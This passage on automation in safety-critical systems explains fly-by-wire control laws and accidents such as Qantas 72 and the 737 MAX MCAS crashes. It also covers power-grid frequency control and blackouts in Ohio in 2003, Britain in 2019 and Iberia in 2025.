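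Supporters and critics of fly-by-wire can both cite the 2009 ditching of an A320 in the Hudson River, which all 155 people on board survived. US investigators found that envelope protection let the captain pull fully back on the sidestick near the water without risking a stall. They also found that a damping function in the same software had weakened his last nose-up commands.

Neither approach prevents every accident. In June 1988, months after the A320 entered service, a crew flew one low and slow past an air show at Habsheim in France and applied power too late. The aircraft did not stall, but it flew into the trees, and three people died.

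The Airbus approach seems better for emergencies that its designers anticipated. Boeing's is better when the computer has the wrong information, because a limit based on a false angle-of-attack reading can be worse than no limit.

### How the control laws degrade when sensors fail

Airbus dealt with this problem by removing the protections when the data behind them become unreliable. An A320 normally flies in "normal law", with all its protections. If enough sensors or computers fail, it reverts to "alternate law", in which the stick still commands a load factor but the firm protection against stalling is gone. A warning takes its place, along with a gentle nose-down tendency that the pilot can override. In "direct law", the elevators follow the stick, and the pilot has to adjust the tailplane by hand. The mechanical backup comes below direct law.

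Losing functions in this order is sensible because each step relies on less information than the one before. But it leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is less forgiving of mistakes when something has already gone wrong. Air France 447 entered alternate law in 2009 when ice blocked its speed probes.

The system also depends on the voting being right. In November 2008, a crew was checking an A320 near Perpignan before an airline returned it to its owner. Workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the climb, and both stuck at almost the same angle. Voting made this common-cause failure worse, because the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working.

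The crew then slowed down at low altitude to check the stall protection, which could no longer work. The computers had gradually moved the tailplane to its full nose-up setting to hold the aircraft level. As the aircraft stalled, it reverted to direct law, in which the crew had to adjust the tailplane by hand, and a message to do so appeared in the cockpit. They did not, and when they applied full power, the nose rose out of control. All seven people on board died.

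### How the Gripen's pilot and software amplified each other

Sharing control between a pilot and a computer can be dangerous even when the data is correct. Saab's JAS 39 Gripen, a small Swedish fighter, is unstable by design. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype was landing at Linköping in gusty wind on its sixth flight when the nose began to swing up and down. The test pilot, Lars Rådeström, tried to stop the swings, but they grew. The aircraft struck the runway and rolled over, and Rådeström escaped with a broken arm.

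Saab revised the software. On 8 August 1993, Rådeström was displaying a production Gripen over a festival in Stockholm when he moved the stick quickly to level the wings. The aircraft rolled too far, and when he corrected, it rolled too far the other way. Within seconds he had to eject. The aircraft fell on an island close to large crowds, but nobody died.

Engineers traced the problem to the speed at which the control surfaces can move. Suppose an actuator can move a surface at 50 degrees per second, and the pilot and software together demand a swing of 20 degrees each way, once a second. Following that demand exactly would take a peak speed of 2π × 20, or about 126 degrees per second. The surface therefore moves at its top speed all the time. In the quarter of a second that it has for each half of a stroke, it gets only 12.5 degrees from the centre, and it reverses when the falling demand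 drops to meet it. That happens at an angle θ after the peak of the demand, where

cos θ = 12.5 / 20

θ is about 51 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, so the surface runs about 0.14 seconds late. If the same demand were 5 degrees each way, the peak speed would be 31 degrees per second and the actuator would keep up.

So the delay appears only when the movements are large, which is when the pilot is most alarmed. The pilot sees no response and moves the stick further, which adds to the delay. In the terms used for a hunting steam engine, gain and delay rise together. In an unstable aircraft, the software also uses the same surfaces to keep the aircraft from diverging, and while they are moving at top speed for the pilot, they can't move any faster to stabilise it.

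Similar trouble had occurred in 1977, when the space shuttle *Enterprise* began to oscillate while landing. NASA then flew the F-8 with artificial delays in its controls to study how much delay a pilot could cope with. The traditional term, "pilot-induced oscillation", implies the pilot is at fault. Many engineers now prefer "aircraft-pilot coupling", which is fairer because the pilot and the control system might each have been stable alone.

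Saab's second fix applies when a control surface is moving at its speed limit. If the pilot reverses the stick, the software reverses the surface at once, even if the surface has not yet reached the position demanded earlier. The resulting movement is smaller than the pilot requested but comes at the right time.

### How bad data pitched Qantas 72 down

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with speed, attitude and angle of attack, began to send occasional spikes of false data labelled as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), concludes that the unit was probably labelling one measurement as another, so that a different quantity could appear as an angle of attack.

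The flight computers compared all three units and usually used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either reading jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every kind of spike, but if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers were returning to live data, they accepted it. Using the middle value of the three readings would have excluded it. However, averaging two sensors on opposite sides of the nose cancels the error that appears when the aircraft flies slightly sideways.

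The computers responded to an apparent stall by pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not immediately override them. When the captain pulled back on the stick, the aircraft did not respond at first. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level and the aircraft lost 650 feet. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later.

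The crew had been receiving warnings for two minutes before the first dive, but most were false and none pointed to the danger. They declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, and the ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

The ATSB found that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That was within the certification limit of about one in 10 million flight hours for a "hazardous" event. The reference unit's fault had appeared three times in 128 million hours. Flight testing was very unlikely to find such a combination by chance. But the ATSB concluded that Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit in its design and checking processes, a possibility an engineer could have examined on paper.

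Airbus gave crews a procedure for handling a faulty unit, then redesigned the algorithm. The unit's manufacturer agreed to improve its self-tests. The ATSB could not establish what had triggered the fault. It considered a high-energy particle striking a chip, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

### How one sensor brought down two 737 MAX aircraft

In the Boeing 737 MAX, unlike the fly-by-wire A320, the control column still works the elevators through cables and hydraulics. But the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically move the whole tailplane with an electric motor.

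Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, produced extra lift at high angles of attack. This made the column too light to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, and US rules require the force to increase steadily. MCAS compensated by turning the tailplane to push the nose down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. The system activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the tailplane by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar handling weakness at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The new version could move the tailplane by 2.5 degrees, about half of its nose-down range, and could do so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing also removed the load-factor condition, which left angle of attack as the only measurement that triggered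 MCAS, and the system took that measurement from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

Engineers had thus increased the authority fourfold and removed the only independent check. The second sensor was already on the aircraft.

If MCAS moved the tailplane wrongly, Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots to recognise a runaway tailplane, correct it with the switches on the control column, and cut off the motor. The US House transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had worked from guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the tailplane about 1.1 degrees in that time, and could complete the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

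The simulator tests were also too simple. US investigators found that Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS movement without the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had set it up wrongly. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the crew got alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft. The pilots could see the tailplane's adjustment wheel turning, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

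Pulling back on the column would have stopped other automatic movements of the tailplane, but it did not stop MCAS. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that moved the tailplane.

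After the crash, Boeing told pilots to do that. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after takeoff and read about 75 degrees. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the adjustment wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS moved the tailplane again, and all 157 people on board died. US investigators later argued that the Ethiopian report had paid too little attention to the crew's handling, including their failure to reduce the high thrust. The criticism has some basis, but the safety case had assumed that ordinary crews would manage this situation.

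Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and US authorities cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it with the column. Regulators also required simulator training for pilots.

### Why Airbus recalled 6,000 aircraft in 2025

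On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes official records. The uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA). It probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another.

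Airbus suspected corrupted data inside an ELAC, which could move the elevators directly. No outside sensor seems to have been wrong. According to the airline's filing, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the crew had a fault message for the pitch function of ELAC 2. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive by itself, and the crew then diverted to Tampa.

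The incident did little harm, but *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could stress the aircraft beyond its structural limits. On 28 November, regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the next flight, apart from short repositioning flights without passengers. Industry sources told Reuters that the order would affect about 6,000 jets, more than half of the A320 fleet (*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025).

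Airlines fixed most of the aircraft by restoring the previous software. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255 before parts. Soon afterwards, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work. Airlines could move quickly because they had an older version known to work.

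The physical cause is less certain. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. But Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that researchers at the Surrey Space Centre found normal radiation levels for that altitude on the day. High-energy particles from outside the solar system arrive constantly and could have had the same effect. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), the researchers call the event "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72, although a particle strike is unproven there too.

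The source of the radiation matters less than why a single corrupted value could move the elevators. EASA attributes the weakness to a software update, which was meant to protect against loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep spare copies of the critical data. He acknowledges that this is a guess, and US investigators had not finished their work when he published it in May 2026. His explanation would account for why aircraft with the older software had flown through the same radiation for years without this failure.

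### What accident rates can show about fly-by-wire

These cases are rare, so they cannot show whether fly-by-wire has made flying safer overall. Airbus has tried to answer that by comparing accident rates across generations of airliners. The third generation has electronic cockpit displays and computers that manage navigation, and the fourth adds fly-by-wire with envelope protection. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the fourth generation and 0.12 to 0.14 for the third.

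The fatal accident rate for loss of control in flight is 90 per cent lower in the fourth generation, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*. This is the best statistical evidence for envelope protection, because loss of control is the kind of accident it should prevent, and the gap is wider than the threefold difference for accidents in general.

Airbus has an interest in the result, however, and a comparison of individual aircraft types is less favorable. The figures below come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and Boeing also has an interest in how the types compare. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

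| Aircraft | Flight controls | Hull losses to 2025 | Hull losses per million departures | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, original engines | Fly-by-wire | 32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 737 Next Generation | Mainly cables and hydraulics | 23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A320neo family | Fly-by-wire | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | Mainly cables and hydraulics | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

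The original A320 family and the 737 Next Generation are the closest match, since airlines use them for the same work, and their accident records are almost identical. If fly-by-wire alone cut accidents to a third, we would expect the A320 to have a much better record. The comparison slightly disadvantages the A320, which entered service nine years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Many hull losses also involve runways or fires, which envelope protection does not affect. Still, the similar records suggest that much of the gap between generations comes from something other than fly-by-wire.

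The newer pair has had too few accidents for a comparison to show much. The MAX's two hull losses were the MCAS crashes. The A320neo's only hull loss came in 2022, when an aircraft taking off from Lima hit a fire engine on the runway, which no flight control system would have prevented.

Terrain warnings, collision avoidance and pilot training also improved while airlines were buying fourth-generation aircraft, and Airbus itself gives some of the credit to safety culture. Worldwide, fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Comparing both generations over the same ten years removes some of this effect, but older aircraft often end up with airlines that have less money for training and maintenance. The operator matters a great deal. IATA's figures for accidents of all kinds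 in 2025 were 0.98 per million flights for airlines on its safety audit registry and 2.55 for the rest (InTravelReport, 2026), a gap nearly as large as the one between the generations.

Airbus's fourth generation of aircraft includes both the Boeing 777 and 787, which let pilots override the flight limits, and Airbus models that don't, so the grouping cannot settle the argument over how much authority pilots should have.

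## How power grids automated frequency control

A power grid joins hundreds of power stations, many of them owned by competing companies, whereas an aircraft has one crew. The wires store almost no energy, so the stations together have to match demand from second to second, though none of them controls it. Engineers automated most of this work in layers. The fastest layer needs no controller, while a person with a telephone still handles the slowest.

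### Why frequency shows the balance of supply and demand

Mains electricity is alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. This rate is the grid's frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). Electrical forces keep the large conventional generators on a grid spinning in step, and the generators' speed sets the frequency. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that sets North American reliability standards, treats each grid as one large machine.

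When customers use more power than the generators are supplying, the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in the generators' spinning shafts, which slow down and lower the grid's frequency. When there is a surplus, the shafts speed up and the frequency rises. Any power station can therefore detect a mismatch between supply and demand just by measuring the frequency at its own connection.

Suppose the spinning machines on a 50 Hz grid hold 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and a power station supplying 1 gigawatt suddenly disconnects. The energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so losing 2 per cent of the energy costs about 1 per cent of the speed. The frequency f therefore starts to change at

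df/dt = −f × ΔP / (2E)

where ΔP is the missing power and E the stored energy. Here that is 50 × 1 / 400, a fall of 0.125 Hz per second. After four seconds the machines have given up 4 of their 200 gigawatt-seconds, and the frequency is down by half a hertz if nothing else responds. Britain's normal operating limit is 49.5 Hz, so the grid has already reached the edge. If the frequency falls much further, generators start disconnecting to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

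Four seconds is too short for an operator to notice the fall in frequency, find out how much power is missing, choose other power stations that could increase their output and telephone them, although it is many times longer than a human reaction time.

Inertia, the tendency of the spinning masses to keep turning, slows the fall in frequency but does not stop it. With half the stored energy, the frequency would drop half a hertz in two seconds. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that have no shaft turning in step with the grid. They slow the fall in this way only if their software imitates inertia, so a grid that relies on them more tends to have less time to respond.

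### How droop lets generators share a shortage

Over the next few seconds, governors at the power stations open valves and raise output. They do the same job as Watt's governor, and grid engineers deliberately kept the offset that had been a fault in a mill engine. Droop is the percentage fall in frequency that would move a generator through its whole output range:

ΔP / P = −(Δf / f₀) / R

Here P is the generator's rated output, ΔP the change in its output, Δf the change in frequency, f₀ the normal frequency and R the droop. A typical droop is 5 per cent. If the frequency on a 50 Hz grid falls by 0.1 Hz, or 0.2 per cent, a 500-megawatt generator with this droop raises its output by 20 megawatts, or 4 per cent of its rating.

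Droop gives each generator a definite output at each frequency, so all of them share a shortage in proportion to their size, without communicating. Without droop, if two governors were both set to hold exactly 50 Hz and one's sensor read slightly low, that governor would keep opening its valve while the other kept closing its own, until one machine was at full output and the other was idle.

Suppose generators with a combined rating of 25 gigawatts respond to the loss in the example. At 5 per cent droop they add 10 gigawatts for each hertz the frequency falls, so they replace the missing gigawatt once it is 0.1 Hz low. The frequency dips further at first because valves and steam take time to respond. The generators also need spare capacity, since one already at full output cannot add more. Droop leaves the grid at 49.9 Hz, so something else has to bring it back to 50.

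### How Cohn's tie-line control replaced the telephone

When a utility ran an isolated grid, an operator could watch one frequency meter and telephone the power stations. But the utility needed enough spare capacity to replace its largest generator. Neighbouring utilities could share that reserve by connecting their grids, so they built tie-lines between their areas and agreed how much power would flow across them.

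After power companies connected their grids, a generator failure lowered the frequency everywhere at once, so operators could no longer use the frequency to tell whose generator had failed. They could phone each other to find out, but ten companies have 45 possible pairs to coordinate, and demand kept changing while they talked.

The two obvious automatic rules both caused trouble. Under "flat frequency" control, every area raises its output until the frequency recovers, so neighbours cover a shortage that isn't theirs and the flows between areas depart from what the companies agreed. Under "flat tie-line" control, each area holds its agreed flows. When an area's governors raise output to help a neighbour, the area exports more than agreed, so its controller cuts generation during the emergency.

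Course notes from Iowa State University credit engineers led by Nathan Cohn with solving this problem. Cohn worked for the instrument maker Leeds & Northrup and set out the method in articles from 1950 onwards. Each area combines its two errors into one number, the area control error, or ACE:

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Imports count as negative exports. B is the area's frequency bias, the megawatts the area should contribute for each 0.1 Hz of frequency deviation, expressed as a negative number. The 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. North American operators also subtract a small correction for meter error.

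In a simple example, two connected areas, North and South, have no power scheduled to flow between them. For each 0.1 Hz fall in frequency, generators and customers in North together offset 600 megawatts of lost supply, and those in South offset 400. Customers contribute because some motors slow down and use less power. If a 500-megawatt generator fails in South, the frequency settles 0.05 Hz below normal. North covers 300 megawatts of the loss and South covers 200, so 300 megawatts flow from North to South across the tie-line.

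North's ACE = 300 − 10 × (−600) × (−0.05) = 300 − 300 = 0

South's ACE = −300 − 10 × (−400) × (−0.05) = −300 − 200 = −500

South's controller raises generation by 500 megawatts, the amount South lost. North's controller does nothing, and North's governors cut the extra generation they had added as the frequency recovers. Each controller's only information about where the failure occurred comes from its own tie-line meters and the frequency.

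The result is exact only because each bias matches the area's actual response, which operators have to estimate. NERC cites Cohn's finding that it is better to set the bias too large than too small. If North's bias were too small, its ACE would be positive and its controller would start withdrawing help that South still needed.

In automatic generation control (AGC), a computer in the control centre recalculates the area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds and sends new targets to the power stations. AGC acts over about one to ten minutes. It is a form of supervisory control because the governors still make the moment-to-moment adjustments.

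### Where dispatchers and load shedding fit in

From about ten minutes after a failure, human dispatchers handle much of the frequency control. They start power stations to replace the reserves that the failure used up, so the grid is ready for the next one. They also correct small errors that build up. If a grid averages 60.002 Hz for ten hours, clocks that count its cycles gain 1.2 seconds, and a dispatcher may have to lower the target frequency for a while.

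If the frequency keeps falling despite the governors, relays disconnect blocks of customers. This is called load shedding, and it deliberately cuts power to a few customers to avoid a possible blackout for everybody. It works in stages, each with its own frequency threshold. People set the thresholds and choose the neighbourhoods in advance, so the relays can act within a fraction of a second without waiting for approval.

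### How an alarm system failed without anyone noticing

On 14 August 2003, the software that people relied on to decide when to intervene failed, although the frequency control worked well enough. The failure began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the local grid and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw a wider region.

MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines scattered measurements into a consistent picture of the whole network. A second program takes that picture and tests what would happen if another line or power station failed. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence:

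| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results, because its model shows a disconnected line as still in service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has fixed the model, but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on and goes to lunch |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and its programs move to a backup |
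| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully back in service |
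| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the collapse begins to spread |

The alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and new data filled its input buffers until they overflowed. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the cause as a flaw in software compiled from four million lines of C code. The flaw let two processes write to the same data at once, though this almost never happened.

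The backup server received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later, which makes this a common-cause failure. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running. The technicians mistook this for success and did not ask the control room whether any alarms were coming through.

FirstEnergy's system could have warned its operators that the alarm program had failed, but nobody had set it up to do so. When no alarms sound, a control room looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has failed. Some paper charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

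Most of the underlying data was still correct, and the operators could have checked it screen by screen if they had known they needed to. The neighbouring utility AEP telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of an alarm as evidence that the report was wrong and dismissed it. This was the most harmful effect of the silent failure, because operators who know their alarms are off will probably take such a call seriously.

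MISO should have been the second line of defence. Its alarms registered FirstEnergy's line failures, but staff had to look up which line each alarm referred to, and they missed the failures. Its state estimator was also out of action for almost four hours, for an unrelated and ordinary reason. FirstEnergy's server failures also interrupted its AGC, apparently without affecting the blackout. The grid could do without that controller for a quarter of an hour because the governors kept working and neighbouring systems could make up the difference.

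The three lines that hit trees were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so they were not overloaded. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A relay disconnected the fourth line even though the line had no short circuit. Relays of this kind detect short circuits by low voltage combined with high current, which a badly overloaded line can also produce.

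Within minutes, hundreds of generators had shut down across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some areas had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The investigators found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the spread. Human operators had to make that decision, and they did not know they were in an emergency.

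FirstEnergy's operators had worked without alarms for almost an hour and a half before one of them reported the problem. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the causes to organisations and remarks that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". The same reasoning applies to the software, because no utility can rule out every rare bug, but FirstEnergy could have installed a monitor for its alarm program.

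Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, as the Task Force had urged. A NERC standard that took effect in 2018 requires a separate monitor that tells operators when their alarm processor has failed. Such a monitor has to check that alarms are being processed, because in Ohio a check that the programs were running had passed even though alarm processing had failed.

### How Britain's load shedding worked and its trains did not

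At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault, as it does many times a year. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts and the Little Barford gas power station lost 641, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*. Small generators on local networks also shut down, removing about 500 megawatts more.

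The losses totaled nearly 1,900 megawatts. The system operator held about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected, but it had not allowed for several losses from one lightning strike.

Loss-of-mains protection disconnected the small generators. If a fault cuts part of a local network off from the main grid, a generator there could keep wires live that repair crews think are dead. A relay therefore disconnects the generator when it detects signs of separation, such as a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave or a rapid change of frequency. But lightning can cause such a shift, and the loss of a large power station can cause such a frequency change, while the generator is still connected to the main grid. Many older British relays disconnected at 0.125 Hz per second, the rate in the example above. Engineers chose that setting for a grid with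 more inertia and fewer small generators.

The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz and began to recover. Then Little Barford lost a gas turbine, and the frequency fell again, to 48.8 Hz, the threshold for the first stage of load shedding. Relays cut off about 1 gigawatt, or 5 per cent of demand, according to AFRY's *GB load loss on 9 August 2019*. Current± (2019) reported that more than a million customers lost power.

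The relays worked as a fallback and stopped the fall in frequency. Control room staff ordered more generation and restored normal frequency about five minutes after the lightning. Local network companies reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes.

Passengers sat on stranded trains for hours after the grid had recovered. Software on around 60 commuter trains in and around London had shut down the motors when the supply frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the overhead wires never lost power. Drivers could restart some of the trains, but on roughly half of them a newer software version had turned the shutdown into a lock that drivers could not clear, so a technician had to come on board to restart the train.

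*9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, records that the companies behind the two power stations voluntarily paid £4.5 million each. Network companies also began paying owners of small generators to change their relays so that an ordinary fall in frequency would no longer disconnect the generators. The grid-wide frequency controls had worked, and the worst weaknesses were in software that other people had installed to protect their own equipment.

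### Why voltage mattered more than frequency in the Iberian blackout

The same weakness did far more damage in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. The panel also prepared a briefing for ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe because it began with voltage that was too high.

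Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, so a generator in Portugal can help correct a shortage in Germany, but voltage varies from place to place. Engineers control voltage with reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so high voltage around Granada has to be corrected nearby.

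In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the Iberian grid oscillated twice. Following their procedures, operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This worked, but it also raised the voltage, because high-voltage lines produce reactive power when they carry little power. During the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was too low.

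Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rose quickly. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that, at a typical setting, the cut removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption.

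At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off plants that had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European limit of 420, but the relay was protecting the 220-kilovolt side. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz disconnected and 727 megawatts was lost. Another 928 megawatts was lost over the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 Iberia was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 the last link to France stopped carrying power.

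Each disconnection made sense for the plant's owner, since excess voltage can destroy insulation and electronics. But each plant had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage at its neighbours and brought their relays closer to tripping. The result was a runaway process, like the leaning stick, even though each protective device worked as intended.

Some of the relays were also set badly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found some with thresholds below what the rules required, and some that acted instantly when a short delay would have let a voltage spike pass. The rules left almost no margin. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

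Load shedding operated as designed but could not help. Its relays respond to low frequency, and by the time the frequency fell, high voltage had already caused more than 2 gigawatts of generation to disconnect. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said in June 2025 that the defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this type.

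In the panel's simulations, more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Many people blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, because solar plants were supplying much of Spain's power. The rule that stopped solar and wind plants from responding to voltage mattered more than the choice of solar and wind power. Conventional power stations, which were supposed to respond, often delivered less than their reference values.

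### Why the last 38 seconds were too fast for people

Spain had unused equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of its shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow in the final 38 seconds, and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise.

How fast such equipment must act depends on how long relays wait before disconnecting a plant. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, simulated this timing on four test grids, one of which reproduces the Iberian mechanism. They assumed that the fastest electronic devices begin to act after 20 milliseconds and that manually switched reactors take 30 seconds. In their tests, the available automatic controls could protect every plant if relays waited at least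 160 milliseconds, but some plants disconnected regardless of the controls if relays waited 20 milliseconds or less.

In one simulation by Albustami and colleagues, a sudden loss of demand pushed the voltage at a plant above its relay's threshold. When the plants did not respond, the relay disconnected the plant after 160 milliseconds, and nine others followed. When plants absorbed an extra 48 megavars of reactive power, the voltage fell and the relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have disconnected the plant. Across 108 such events, plants disconnected 1,363 times without the extra control. With it, none disconnected within the two seconds that the researchers examined.

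The perfect score depends on relays that reset as soon as the voltage drops below the threshold, but many relays on real grids reset only after it falls somewhat further. Small errors in measuring the voltage also change how much reserve operators need. Still, the result shows that designers need to account for the relay's delay as well as the controller's speed. No corrective control would have been fast enough for the Spanish plants that disconnected instantly, and only a lower starting voltage or a different setting could have kept them connected.

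The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically, having plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and creating defence plans that respond to rapid voltage changes. Responsibility for the blackout is still disputed. pv magazine interpreted the report as dividing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the power companies and the regulatory rules, while Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

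### What people still do in control rooms

People kept the tasks that can take minutes or hours and need information the automatic controllers don't have. A governor, for example, responds only to the frequency at its own terminals. Human operators decide which power stations should be available the next day, when a line can go out of service for repair and how much reserve to buy. They also talk to neighbouring operators about problems that cross a border.

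These judgements can go wrong too. On the evening before the Iberian blackout, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Red Eléctrica replaced it with another unit overnight, then ran security checks in the morning and concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. The operators had time to think about that decision. But according to pv magazine, they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power they had requested from generators and what they were getting, so they could not easily tell how much voltage control they had left.

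Operators can also order load shedding before any relay triggers it. This is the hardest of their remaining tasks, because they must cut off customers while the grid is still supplying them. It is worth leaving to people when a threat develops over half an hour, as it did in Ohio, and has not yet reached the automatic thresholds. However, someone has to notice the threat, and people in vigilance experiments have been poor at watching for rare events.

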